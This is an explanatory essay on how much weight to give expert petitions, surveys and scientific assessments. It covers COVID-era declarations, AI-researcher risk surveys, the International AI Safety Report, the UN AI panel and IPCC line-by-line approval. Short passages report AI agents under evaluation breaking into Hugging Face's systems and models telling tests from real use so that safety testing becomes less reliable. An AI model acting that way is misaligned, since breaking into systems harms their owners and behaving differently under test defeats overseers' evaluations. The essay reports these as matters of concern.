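| Top-cited among them | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Top-cited in a random sample of 30 from the longer lists | 5 | 3 |
| Original signatories with a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 | 34 |
| Original signatories with over 50,000 followers, April 2021 | 3 | 10 |
| Names available to check, April 2021 | 443 | 3,600 |

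Ioannidis concluded that the declaration was clearly not a fringe minority report, and that its opponents' large following on Twitter may have made their strategy look dominant.

The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out the main flaw in *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022). Ioannidis had set out to learn whether the declaration was a minority view among experts, but he measured how expert its signatories were. His database covers about 8 million authors, so the top 2% would be about 160,000 people. Only 21 of them signed one text and 15 the other, so we can learn almost nothing from the signatures about what the rest thought.

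Other critics objected to the measures. Ioannidis had calculated a "Kardashian index", which compares a scientist's Twitter following with the number of followers expected from their citations. The medical blogger Orac (2022) objected that the index had always been a joke about scientists' obsession with citation counts. Gelman at first read the whole article as satire, until his commenters persuaded him otherwise. In a response on the journal's website, Michael Rigby rejected the assumption that citations and Twitter activity reflect scientific quality or influence on policy. Ioannidis had conceded that both measures have limitations. The figures show that the memorandum's supporters had far more followers, but not that this is why people thought the supporters were the majority.

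Citation counts also cannot show whether a signatory was an expert on this question. The declaration's top-cited signatories included specialists in nutrition, meteorology and philosophy, but none in virology or respiratory medicine, as the memorandum's did. That seems to favour the memorandum, but a decision about lockdowns also depends on economics, schooling and mental health, and nobody was an expert on all of these subjects. Ioannidis had warned in 2020 that infectious disease experts may know too little about the subjects outside their field.

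The comparison does at least show that scientists were not unanimous, since a few dozen accomplished scientists supported each strategy. Outsiders could conclude little more, partly because the declaration's site gave names and affiliations for only 443 of the nearly 13,800 medical and public health scientists it counted.

### Independence and interests

Even if every signatory is a relevant expert who believes the text, a list of signatures may be weaker evidence than it seems, because experts influence each other and rely on the same studies.

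A simple statistical model gives a rough idea of how much correlated errors matter. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the average judgement of *n* experts is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 27 experts are equivalent to about 7.5 independent ones and 900 to about 9.9, and no number of experts would be equivalent to more than 10. Nobody knows the true correlation for any real list, but even a small one means that the first few dozen names provide most of the evidence.

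Signatures are also less independent of one another than expert judgements can be. Baeza-Yates told Struckman and Kupiec that he expected the pause letter to have an impact because of who else had signed. Ioannidis worries about junior academics whose department heads invite them to sign, since refusing could embarrass them in front of people who control their careers. He adds that petitions hardly ever disclose signatories' conflicts of interest, which a scientific journal would require.

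A journal's requirement that authors declare competing interests does not always reveal them. On 19 February 2020, The Lancet published a letter from 27 scientists supporting colleagues in China who were fighting COVID-19. The signatories wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin", and declared no competing interests. Emails released later that year showed that one of them, Peter Daszak, had drafted the letter and recruited others to sign it. Daszak was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed US government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. If the virus had come from that laboratory, his organisation would have been in serious trouble.

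In June 2021, 16 months after the letter appeared, The Lancet published an addendum. The editors noted that readers had questioned the original declaration, and they invited all 27 authors to re-evaluate their competing interests. They also printed a much longer disclosure from Daszak, which described EcoHealth Alliance's funding and its work with Chinese institutions.

The disclosure doesn't show where the virus came from, and the other signatories may well have reached their view from the genetic studies the letter cited. But the letter was written by someone with a strong interest in the answer, and it is unknown how many of the others had checked its claim for themselves. Readers in February 2020 thought they had 27 disinterested opinions. The letter also combined a factual claim with an expression of solidarity, so a scientist who mainly wanted to defend Chinese colleagues from abuse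 had to endorse the factual claim too.

### The same 900 names from two different fields

A list of signatures can mislead even if every signatory is a sincere, independent expert, because people who hold a view differ in how willing they are to sign. If 90% of a field of 20,000 experts agree with a statement but only 5% of those sign it, the organisers will collect 900 names. They will also collect 900 if only 10% agree but feel strongly enough that 45% of them sign.

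| | Majority view | Minority view |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who agree | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of them who sign | 5% | 45% |
| Names on the list | 900 | 900 |
| Experts who agree but did not sign | 17,100 | 1,100 |
| Share of all non-signatories who agree | 90% | 6% |

The number of names shows only that at least 900 experts, or 4.5% of the field, agree. It gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other, and both are realistic. A minority whose view is under attack has strong reason to sign, while people in a secure majority may see no point in it. People in a majority may also find it hard to voice their view, which is the problem the Center for AI Safety hoped to solve with its 2023 statement.

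Asking people who did not sign would settle which explanation is right. In a random sample of 100 non-signatories, about 90 would agree if most scientists hold the view, and about six would if only a minority do. Recruiting more signatories could also help, because more than 2,000 genuine names would rule out the minority explanation, under which only 2,000 people hold the view. A record of invitations and refusals is useful mainly if the organisers approached people without regard to their opinions and asked those who refused why.

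Even when a rival statement exists, the lengths of the two lists don't show how a field is divided. In the field where 90% agree, the 2,000 dissenters could publish their own statement, and if 45% of them signed it, it would also have 900 names. Newspapers would then report two lists of equal length from a field divided nine to one. The Great Barrington and John Snow lists could have come from such a field, with either side in the majority, or from one that was evenly divided.

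### Surveys as a check

In a survey, the researcher chooses whom to ask, and people who disagree can be counted. AI researchers have answered several.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (10%) responded. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated".

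These percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Their answers may have been consistent, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to worry about it. But a campaigner could accurately quote the 77% and a sceptic the 43% from the same survey. A signed statement offers people only one wording, chosen by its drafters.

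The research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in autumn 2023. It wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% that advances in AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10% that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Respondents' answers apparently depended on what the wording brought to mind.

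AI has advanced so much since 2023 that these figures are better evidence about wording than about what researchers now believe. Field warned in 2025 that results only a few years old might be invalid.

Low response rates seriously weaken a survey but don't make it worthless. Field heard from about 85 people who thought researchers should be concerned, 8% of those he emailed. If everyone who ignored the email disagreed, the true share would be 8%, and if they all agreed, it would be 98%. Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, a survey gives hardly more certainty than a petition.

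Surveys compare better when one considers how selective the responses would have to be to mislead. In the example above, people with the minority view would have to answer at 81 times the rate of everyone else for their 10% to look like 90%, which is hard to believe. When opinion is more evenly divided, much less selection is enough. A 40% minority would look like a 60% majority if its members answered at 2.25 times the rate of the others, which could easily happen when some researchers care about the subject and others find it tiresome. So surveys like these can distinguish near-consensus from a fringe view, but should not be used to decide which side has a narrow majority.

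A survey's results also depend on whom the researcher invites. Safety researchers made up 9% of Field's respondents, and most of them came from a fellowship programme he had taken part in. They strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. With more safety researchers in the sample, the 43% would have been lower.

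No choice of mix is neutral, because it depends on who counts as an expert on AI risk. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least familiar respondents were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to look for them. A survey of AI researchers can therefore have much the same problem as the Oregon Petition, though far less severely, by counting people whose expertise is in a related field rather than in AI risk.

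### A checklist for reading a list of names

1. Count the signatories who have worked on the question in the text, and ignore the headline total.
2. Check that the names are public and that someone has confirmed them.
3. Look for interviews or comments in which signatories explain why they signed. If their reasons differ, rely only on the claim they share.
4. Find out who drafted the text and recruited the first names, and what they stood to lose if the claim was false.
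5. Ask how many people the organisers approached, how they chose them, and why some refused.
6. Look for a survey that reached people who did not sign. Read the exact question, the response rate and the date before comparing it with the statement.
7. Without such a survey, treat the number of relevant names as the minimum number of experts who agree with at least part of the text, and don't turn it into a share of the field.

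## Writing an assessment of the evidence

The procedure behind an assessment is a better guide to how far it can be trusted than the names on it. The most important details are who could change the text and who saw it before publication.

The IPCC, the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI follow much the same steps. They differ mostly in how much control governments keep and how much time the authors have.

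| Step | IPCC chapters | *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | UN panel, *Preliminary Report*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Member governments | AI Safety Summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Scope | Outline agreed by governments | Set by the report's team after consultation | Set by the panel, non-military uses only |
| Authors | Hundreds, mostly nominated by governments and organisations | Over 30 writers under a chair | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
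| Outside review | Two rounds, the second including governments | Specialists, then government nominees, companies and civil society | None described |
| Replies to comments | Written and published | Changes "where appropriate" | None described |
| Time taken | Nearly four years from outline to first volume | About a year | About three months |

### Mandate and scope

A mandate determines which questions an assessment can cover. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for what became the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel grew out of a recommendation by a body advising the Secretary-General. Minkara (2026) recounts that this body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that those discussions needed a scientific basis. When the General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025, it limited the panel's work to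 non-military uses. The United Nations report of July 2026 therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the misuse of chemical and biological technologies.

The IPCC's member governments agreed on the chapter outline for the Sixth Assessment in September 2017. Governments had less influence over the AI safety report. Experts they nominated helped shape the scope of the interim version of the first edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), but the writers kept full discretion over the content.

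In 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They say they narrowed it because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where so much is uncertain, and because a narrower report complements other assessments, including the UN panel's. Leaving out copyright therefore doesn't mean the problem has shrunk.

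The second reason holds only if somebody else covers what the report dropped. The UN panel covers human rights, language and the environment, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that it puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and treats the harms of existing systems much more thinly. The panel's first follow-up, in September 2026, was about losing control of AI agents, although AI and the environment had come first on its list of planned topics. Loss of control already had its own section in the safety report. If this continues, governments will have two assessments of frontier AI and rather less on everything else.

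### Choosing the authors

For the IPCC's Sixth Assessment, governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's own bureau nominated 2,858 people, and the IPCC invited 721 of them, about one in four. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates for the UN panel's 40 places, about one in 65. The Secretary-General recommended the 40, and the General Assembly appointed them.

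The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its artificial intelligence panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no position. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two of the panel's experts are American, but their government's objection does not bind them.

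The 117 votes show that most states wanted such a panel, but they give little evidence of confidence in any one member. The panel had not yet met, so states were voting on people and not on findings. They also had to accept or reject the whole list, much as a signatory has to accept or reject a whole statement. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one Russian nominee, whom its representative linked to the management of a state-owned bank.

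Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the *International AI Safety Report*, working under Bengio with three chapter leads and about 28 others from universities, research institutes and nonprofits. The writers were not chosen by vote, and they had quite different expectations about AI. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton has argued that it will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, while Tom Davidson of Forethought has argued that it could greatly accelerate its own development.

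None of the listed writers works for a company that builds leading AI models, but eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed the draft. Oweke points out for the Council on Foreign Relations that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Both arrangements draw on what company staff know about these systems that outsiders do not, but only the UN panel lets them help decide what stays in the text as well as comment on it.

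The two AI assessments share several people besides Bengio. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, and Hoda Heidari and Balaraman Ravindran contributed to the 2024 interim version. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the safety report's advisory panel in 2024. The UN report also takes the "evidence dilemma" from the safety report, which it cites. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two reports gives a minister less evidence than agreement between two independent reports would.

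### Drafting, review and replies

IPCC authors send a first draft of their chapters to other experts for review and a second to experts and governments, and they have to answer the comments in writing. Review editors, who did not write the chapter, check that the answers address the substance of the comments. The IPCC eventually publishes the drafts, comments and answers. The first volume of the Sixth Assessment had 234 authors and received about 78,000 comments, or some 330 per author. The process is slow and must often be tedious, but anyone who suspects that the authors brushed aside an objection can look up their answer.

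The safety report's review was broad but left less of a record. Specialists read early drafts. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the senior advisers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to the advisory panel of nominees from governments and international organisations. Any of these reviewers could object, but none could insist on a change. The writers and the chair considered the feedback and used it where they judged it "appropriate".

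The advisory panel gave "technical feedback only". The nominees of China and Saudi Arabia therefore could not strike out a sentence that their governments disliked, and nobody can quote the report as something either government has agreed to. The 2024 panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce, but the countries named in 2026 do not include the United States. Its withdrawal removed one source of comments, whereas under the IPCC's rules the withdrawal of a major government could change what a summary includes.

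The UN panel had the least time. It first met in March 2026 and published on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that the members wrote the text in "about a month and a half", according to a UN transcript of the launch. The panel mentions no outside review in its account of the process. It presents the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so the review of this first report comes after publication.

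The haste shows in small errors. The reference list includes several works twice, among them the *International AI Safety Report*. In the disclaimer, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where they presumably meant "unanimous". Neither error affects a finding, but another reader would have caught both and might also have caught substantive errors.

### What each disclaimer lets a reader infer

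The 2026 safety report includes a disclaimer that the text need not represent any contributor's views. This follows from the task, because the writers were asked to synthesize research, and someone can describe a body of evidence fairly while drawing a different conclusion from it. A reader may infer that the writing team thought the text a fair synthesis, that the chair answers for it, and that the reviewers had a chance to point out mistakes, but not that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the senior advisers, believes any given sentence. "Over 100 experts" contributed to the report, but that figure should not be quoted as the number who agree with it.

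Bengio was more open about disagreement in the 2024 interim report. According to the summary, the contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and the contents page listed a section headed "Differing views". The 2026 contents page lists no such section. Disagreements can still appear in the chapters, where they may be more useful, but readers now have to look for them.

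The UN panel's phrase "broad consensus" implies more agreement. Tucker and colleagues quote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that each of the 40 members rejects at least one point. The actual wording is that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", which would still be true if every member accepted all of them.

The main problem with the phrase "broad consensus" is that it can describe very different patterns of dissent. Suppose a report contains 200 findings and each of the panel's 40 members rejects ten of them, so that everyone accepts 95% of the findings. If the 400 rejections are spread evenly, every finding has two dissenters, and a reader can rely on all the findings. But if the rejections all fall on the same 20 findings, half the panel rejects each of those and nobody disputes the other 180. "Broad consensus" would be a fair description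 of both reports, but the 20 contested findings in the second would probably be the ones a minister most wanted to know about.

At the launch, Ressa called the text "the minimum we all agree on" and said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and the most negotiation, which suggests the first pattern. If so, members dealt with strong disagreement by weakening or dropping findings, and the remaining text is safe to quote but may leave out the more serious possibilities. "We all agree" is hard to reconcile with a disclaimer that some members are expected to disagree, unless she meant the main findings and the disclaimer covers the details. A short count of dissenters beside each main finding would have shown whether everyone agreed on them.

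IPCC chapters need no disclaimer like the UN panel's, because each chapter names its lead authors, who are responsible for that chapter and not for the other volumes. An expert on ice sheets does not have to hold a view on rice farming. The UN panel's forty members are jointly responsible for everything from child safety to supply chains, so they inevitably sign off on much that they cannot judge, and the disclaimer is partly an admission of this.

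### What independence gains and loses

At the UN launch, a reporter from AFP asked Bengio whether a panel that makes no recommendations would, like the early IPCC, describe a problem without getting anyone to act on it. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different things and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Governments could discuss what to do at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN meeting that opened in Geneva five days later.

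Because no delegation had to approve the text, the assessment could state that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, or that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Skipping negotiation also saved months.

The scientists gave up influence over governments. A state that has approved a text finds it awkward to dispute it later, and officials who have argued over a paragraph at least know what is in it. No government has approved the UN panel's findings or argued over their wording, and the country with the most AI companies voted against appointing the panel's members. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed its council of states partly to encourage political buy-in. That buy-in would not have been worth having if two-thirds of the council could rewrite a finding. The milder part of the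 proposal, which let states add dissenting footnotes, would have done the scientists little harm, since readers could see both the finding and who objected to it.

Independence from governments also left the panel without rules. In the IPCC, a plenary of all the member states sets the rules for conflicts of interest, drafting and decision-making, and a bureau administers them. Oweke writes that the governments negotiating the UN panel could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, so the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to make the rules as well as apply them. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the British representative urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed.

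Another question is whether the panel is independent of the UN itself. Oweke says governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred a group drawn from several agencies. That office nonetheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN bodies. The three people who helped with drafting came from the United Nations University but answered to the panel on matters of substance, which is a sensible safeguard. Even so, one passage of the report calls a "United Nations-based platform" a "promising option" for talks between AI companies, governments and scientists. The panel's members may well have reached this view on their own, but it comes close to a recommendation and favours their host, so a reader would like to see the drafting record for that passage.

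The co-chairs also separate science from policy less strictly when they speak than the panel does in writing. In the press release for the launch (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were "too high". This is a value judgement, because whether a risk is too high depends on what one is willing to accept. Bengio told reporters that he and Ressa take part in policy discussions outside the panel, which they have every right to do. But readers need to distinguish the co-chairs' statements from the panel's, because the other 38 members did not endorse the press release.

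### The critics and the answers they got

Most published criticism of the UN panel is about what it has not disclosed. Tucker and colleagues wanted to know how members decide when they disagree, how they chose and ranked their topics, and who funds the panel. The report names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions and no declarations of members' interests. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of experts' declarations, and IPCC authors make confidential disclosures that a standing committee reviews. The critics stress that they have no evidence of capture.

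These requests are reasonable, and most would be easy to meet. The critics and their editors disclosed their own connections. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can take these interests into account because they know about them, which is the critics' point about the panel.

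The critics' complaint about evidence is harder to meet. The panel warns that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but then relies on what the critics call "developer-produced and developer-adjacent" evidence for its claims about capabilities. Their example is the estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is growing. That estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests models but does not build them, so the description fits only loosely. The general problem is real, though, and the safety report has it too. Bengio and colleagues base their statement that state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks on security analyses by AI companies. Often only the companies have the data, but an assessment can at least mark which findings depend on a company's own account.

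Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI, in which "machine systems" perceive, learn and act, leaves out the people who build the systems. He credits the panel with saying elsewhere in its report that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm. A definition that 40 people from many disciplines can accept is likely to be bland, and blandness may hide a disagreement over who is responsible.

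The panel has answered some of this, at least indirectly. In July, Tucker and colleagues had found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's output. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) stated that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The question of conflicts of interest has become more pressing. Later that month, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that anyone distorted a finding, and the panel had just published an unflattering account of an incident at OpenAI. But published declarations of interest would have let readers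 weigh the ties before a newspaper reported them.

### Speed as a design choice

A slow assessment is a bigger problem when its subject changes quickly. The IPCC stopped considering new papers for the first volume of its Sixth Assessment in January 2021 and published the volume that August. The planet warms by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 °C a decade. Even at the end of a six-year cycle, a figure for warming so far is out by less than 0.2 °C, so the IPCC has time for two rounds of review.

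AI capabilities change much faster. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, task length doubles at least every seven and a half months. Five months later, the UN panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks had been doubling every four to seven months. At those rates, a published figure for task length would be too low by a factor of three to eight after one year and by a factor of more than a thousand after six. An assessment of AI on the IPCC's timetable would therefore be long out of date.

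At the same rates of growth, the half-hour figure would reach between 80 minutes and just under three hours by December 2026. By then the strongest AI agents were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The gap exists partly because people measure different things. "Reliably" is a higher standard than "often", and a model that nearly always succeeds at half-hour tasks may succeed about half the time at tasks several times as long. The tasks also differ, since a test with a clear right answer is easier than work in a large, untidy codebase. The UN panel's remark that agents would "soon" complete tasks lasting days or weeks has the same ambiguity. At the higher standard, going from half an hour to an eight-hour day would take four doublings, or 16 to 28 months. Anyone comparing two such figures should check the success rate and the kind of task before concluding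 that AI progress has sped up.

Figures on use need similar care. In February the safety report put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more, and in July the UN panel put the number using conversational AI at over a billion. Usage surely grew in between, but the two categories differ, so the gap between the figures is a poor measure of that growth.

Authors can make their findings last longer by reporting a doubling time, which stays useful as long as the trend holds, rather than a level, which starts to go out of date on publication. Findings about mechanisms last even longer. For example, Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety testing less reliable. Readers can understand why this matters without current figures.

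The other remedy is to publish between full reports. Bengio's team issued two short Key Updates between the first and second editions of its report, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November. The IPCC publishes special reports, but the one on 1.5 °C of warming took two years from agreed outline to publication. The UN panel can release thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are needed, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

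The first brief came out on 21 September 2026, about two months after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" so it would be ready when world leaders gathered in New York. An annual report could not have covered the incident in time. But writing about a single recent incident means choosing which one to cover and how to explain it, with little time for anyone to question either choice.

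Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) questioned both two weeks later in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel treated the break-in mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals their developers had not intended, when it was first of all a failure of corporate oversight for which liability law already offers remedies. This is a little unfair, because the panel said in its press release that the "immediate lesson" was that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But it then called the way agents are trained the graver concern, and that ranking is open to dispute. Outside reviewers would probably have raised the same objection in private, and the panel could have answered it in the text.

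A later brief, on how countries can build their capacity to use AI, appeared in the UN Innovation Network's online library in November, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Like the first brief's topic, capacity-building was not on the list of topics the panel published in July, although China had urged the panel in February to treat it as a "core issue". The briefs are meant to let the panel respond to events, but that freedom also makes their topics harder to predict and easier to lobby for. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. That gives the members about ten months from the first report, enough for at least one round of outside review if they decide to hold one.

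## Getting governments to approve a summary line by line

An IPCC summary is published only once no government delegate in the room objects to any line of it. The scientists who drafted it are also there and can refuse changes that contradict their evidence. No government had to agree to the wording of either AI assessment.

The IPCC arrived at this arrangement by trial and error. According to *The Politics of Approval*, delegates from 35 countries approved its first summary, on climate science, at a fairly collegial three-day meeting. A later session to combine the findings of all three working groups for the First Assessment nearly broke down. It ended at four in the morning, a day late, with most delegates crowded onto the podium and shouting at each other. By 1993 the IPCC had written line-by-line approval into its procedures.

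### From draft to approved text

The co-chairs of a working group assemble the drafting team, usually two authors from each chapter. They look for people who can explain a finding aloud to diplomats, because these authors must later defend the text. In the Fifth and Sixth Assessments, 60% of these authors came from 14 countries, and about a third came from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone.

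Governments then comment on the draft in writing. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, counted 4,954 comments on the 43-page draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. Two of them concerned a sentence recommending that heavy industry capture and store carbon "for remaining CO2", meaning the emissions that other measures could not eliminate. Norway, an oil producer, asked the authors to delete those three words, which would have removed the suggestion that carbon capture was a last resort. The island state of Saint Lucia wanted a footnote on the technology's drawbacks.

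The authors revise the draft in response. They check that they can trace each statement to the chapters and try to predict which sentences some government will refuse to accept. De Pryck notes that this can lead to self-censorship, but authors sometimes leave a provocative sentence in and prepare to defend it.

The plenary usually lasts a week, or two if it is online. Governments may receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the plenary opens. Delegates take one sentence at a time and amend it in tracked changes, while the authors answer questions from the podium. Delegates usually object that a sentence is unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced, irrelevant to policy or too prescriptive, or that it breaks the rules of procedure. A delegate whose real concern is oil exports therefore has to argue in these terms. De Pryck, who has observed the sessions, thinks that most comments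 make the text clearer and that some make abstract statements more concrete.

When delegates cannot settle a sentence in plenary, the chair moves the dispute to a separate discussion. A few people may form a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many delegations disagree, they meet in a contact group, co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Contact groups can go on for days, and their number grows towards the end of the week. A country with a single delegate has to choose which to attend.

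The authors have to judge whether any new wording is consistent with the underlying report. Governments could not overrule them without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism, but the authors are under strong pressure to compromise. As a last resort, they can threaten to resign. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 synthesis report, recalls that they did so when governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. By the next day, the delegates had found a version they could accept.

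If no wording satisfies everyone, a footnote can record the disagreement, but governments dislike being named in the summary and usually ask for their reservations to go in the minutes instead. The remaining option is to delete the disputed sentence.

Approval takes so long because many governments can object to each sentence. If each of 195 governments had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, the chance of at least one objection would be 86%. Real sessions go more smoothly than that because a small group of countries does most of the talking and the authors can usually find a compromise, but they are still gruelling. The Quaker United Nations Office, which attended as an observer, reported that the 2023 session on the synthesis report ran 48 hours over schedule and that nobody slept during the last 24.

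According to the IPCC, once a working group has approved its summary, the full Panel must still accept the report but cannot change the summary. Authors may have to adjust the chapters to match the approved text, which once caused a lot of trouble.

### One adjective in Madrid

In November 1995 delegates met in Madrid to approve the climate science summary of the Second Assessment. They argued most over whether people had already changed the climate. Five years earlier, the IPCC had said the observed warming might be natural and that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more. The new draft stated that the balance of evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on global climate.

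Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected that the evidence was too preliminary. John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group, referred the dispute to a smaller drafting group, where Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter on detection, could explain the evidence. As Santer and other scientists later told it, the Saudi delegation sent nobody. A Kenyan delegate who had doubted that the report should include the chapter attended and came back to the plenary convinced. The delegates still had to choose an adjective. Participants remember trying more than two dozen before Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, suggested "discernible".

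The approved sentence reads: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." Both "balance of evidence" and "suggests" imply that some evidence pointed the other way. "Human influence" covers the cooling effect of industrial haze as well as the warming effect of greenhouse gases. The change from "appreciable" to "discernible" did the most to help governments agree, because "appreciable" implies an influence of some size, while "discernible" means only that scientists can make it out against natural variation, whether it is large or small.

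"Discernible" was the weaker word but probably the more accurate one. Much of the new evidence came from comparing the observed pattern of temperature changes with the patterns that models predicted. A match is good evidence that people are affecting the climate, but much poorer evidence of how much. The summary also said that scientists had only a limited ability to quantify the influence. A delegate who wanted to weaken the sentence to protect oil revenues could therefore have improved it. The published accounts come mostly from scientists who were happy with the outcome, so they may make the objectors look less reasonable than they were.

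Santer then revised his chapter, partly to bring it into line with what governments had agreed. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, the former Academy president whose letter later accompanied the Oregon Petition, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review, because sentences expressing doubt had been removed from the published version. Santer and his colleagues replied that the procedures required them to respond to comments from reviewers and from the Madrid meeting. They had followed the rules, but readers had no simple way to see which changes they had made and why. The IPCC now requires a written list of such changes, which deals with this problem.

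Some delegates at Madrid plainly had political reasons for objecting, which makes it hard to believe Houghton's 2007 claim that nobody had ever changed a summary "for political or ideological reasons". The claim that the scientists accepted only changes that the evidence allowed is easier to defend.

### What governments add

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of all eight summaries from the Fourth and Fifth Assessments. Every summary had grown, by between 17% and 53%. The average length rose from 5,572 words to 7,270 in the Fourth Assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the Fifth.

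For the Fifth Assessment's summary on climate impacts, they also classified each change by its purpose. They found 886 revisions. The summary's authors had made 598 of these before delegates began reviewing the text at the plenary, mostly in response to written comments. The other 288, about a third of the total, came during the plenary and accounted for 46% of the added length.

Before the plenary, authors changed the text mainly to make it clearer and more rigorous. In the plenary, they paid more attention to policy relevance, which rose from 6% to 15% of the purposes for changes, and to including more examples, which rose from 8% to 15%. Three long tables passed fairly quickly, perhaps because a government that wanted its concern mentioned could have an example added.

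The final summaries were as readable on several measures as the professionally edited ones the team used for comparison, although most contained more abstract words. Government review made most of them more cohesive, meaning the links between ideas were easier to follow.

This is good evidence that governments do much more than cut and weaken, but the classification could not have revealed much political interference, because none of its 11 categories is for changes that protect a government's interests. If a delegate had softened a sentence to shield an industry, the team would have had to record the change under something like "emphasis" or "balance". One of the four researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced the summary. He called the approval process "a little jewel" in the Inside Climate News article *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* The team needed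 its inside knowledge to work out the reason for each change, but outsiders might have interpreted some motives differently.

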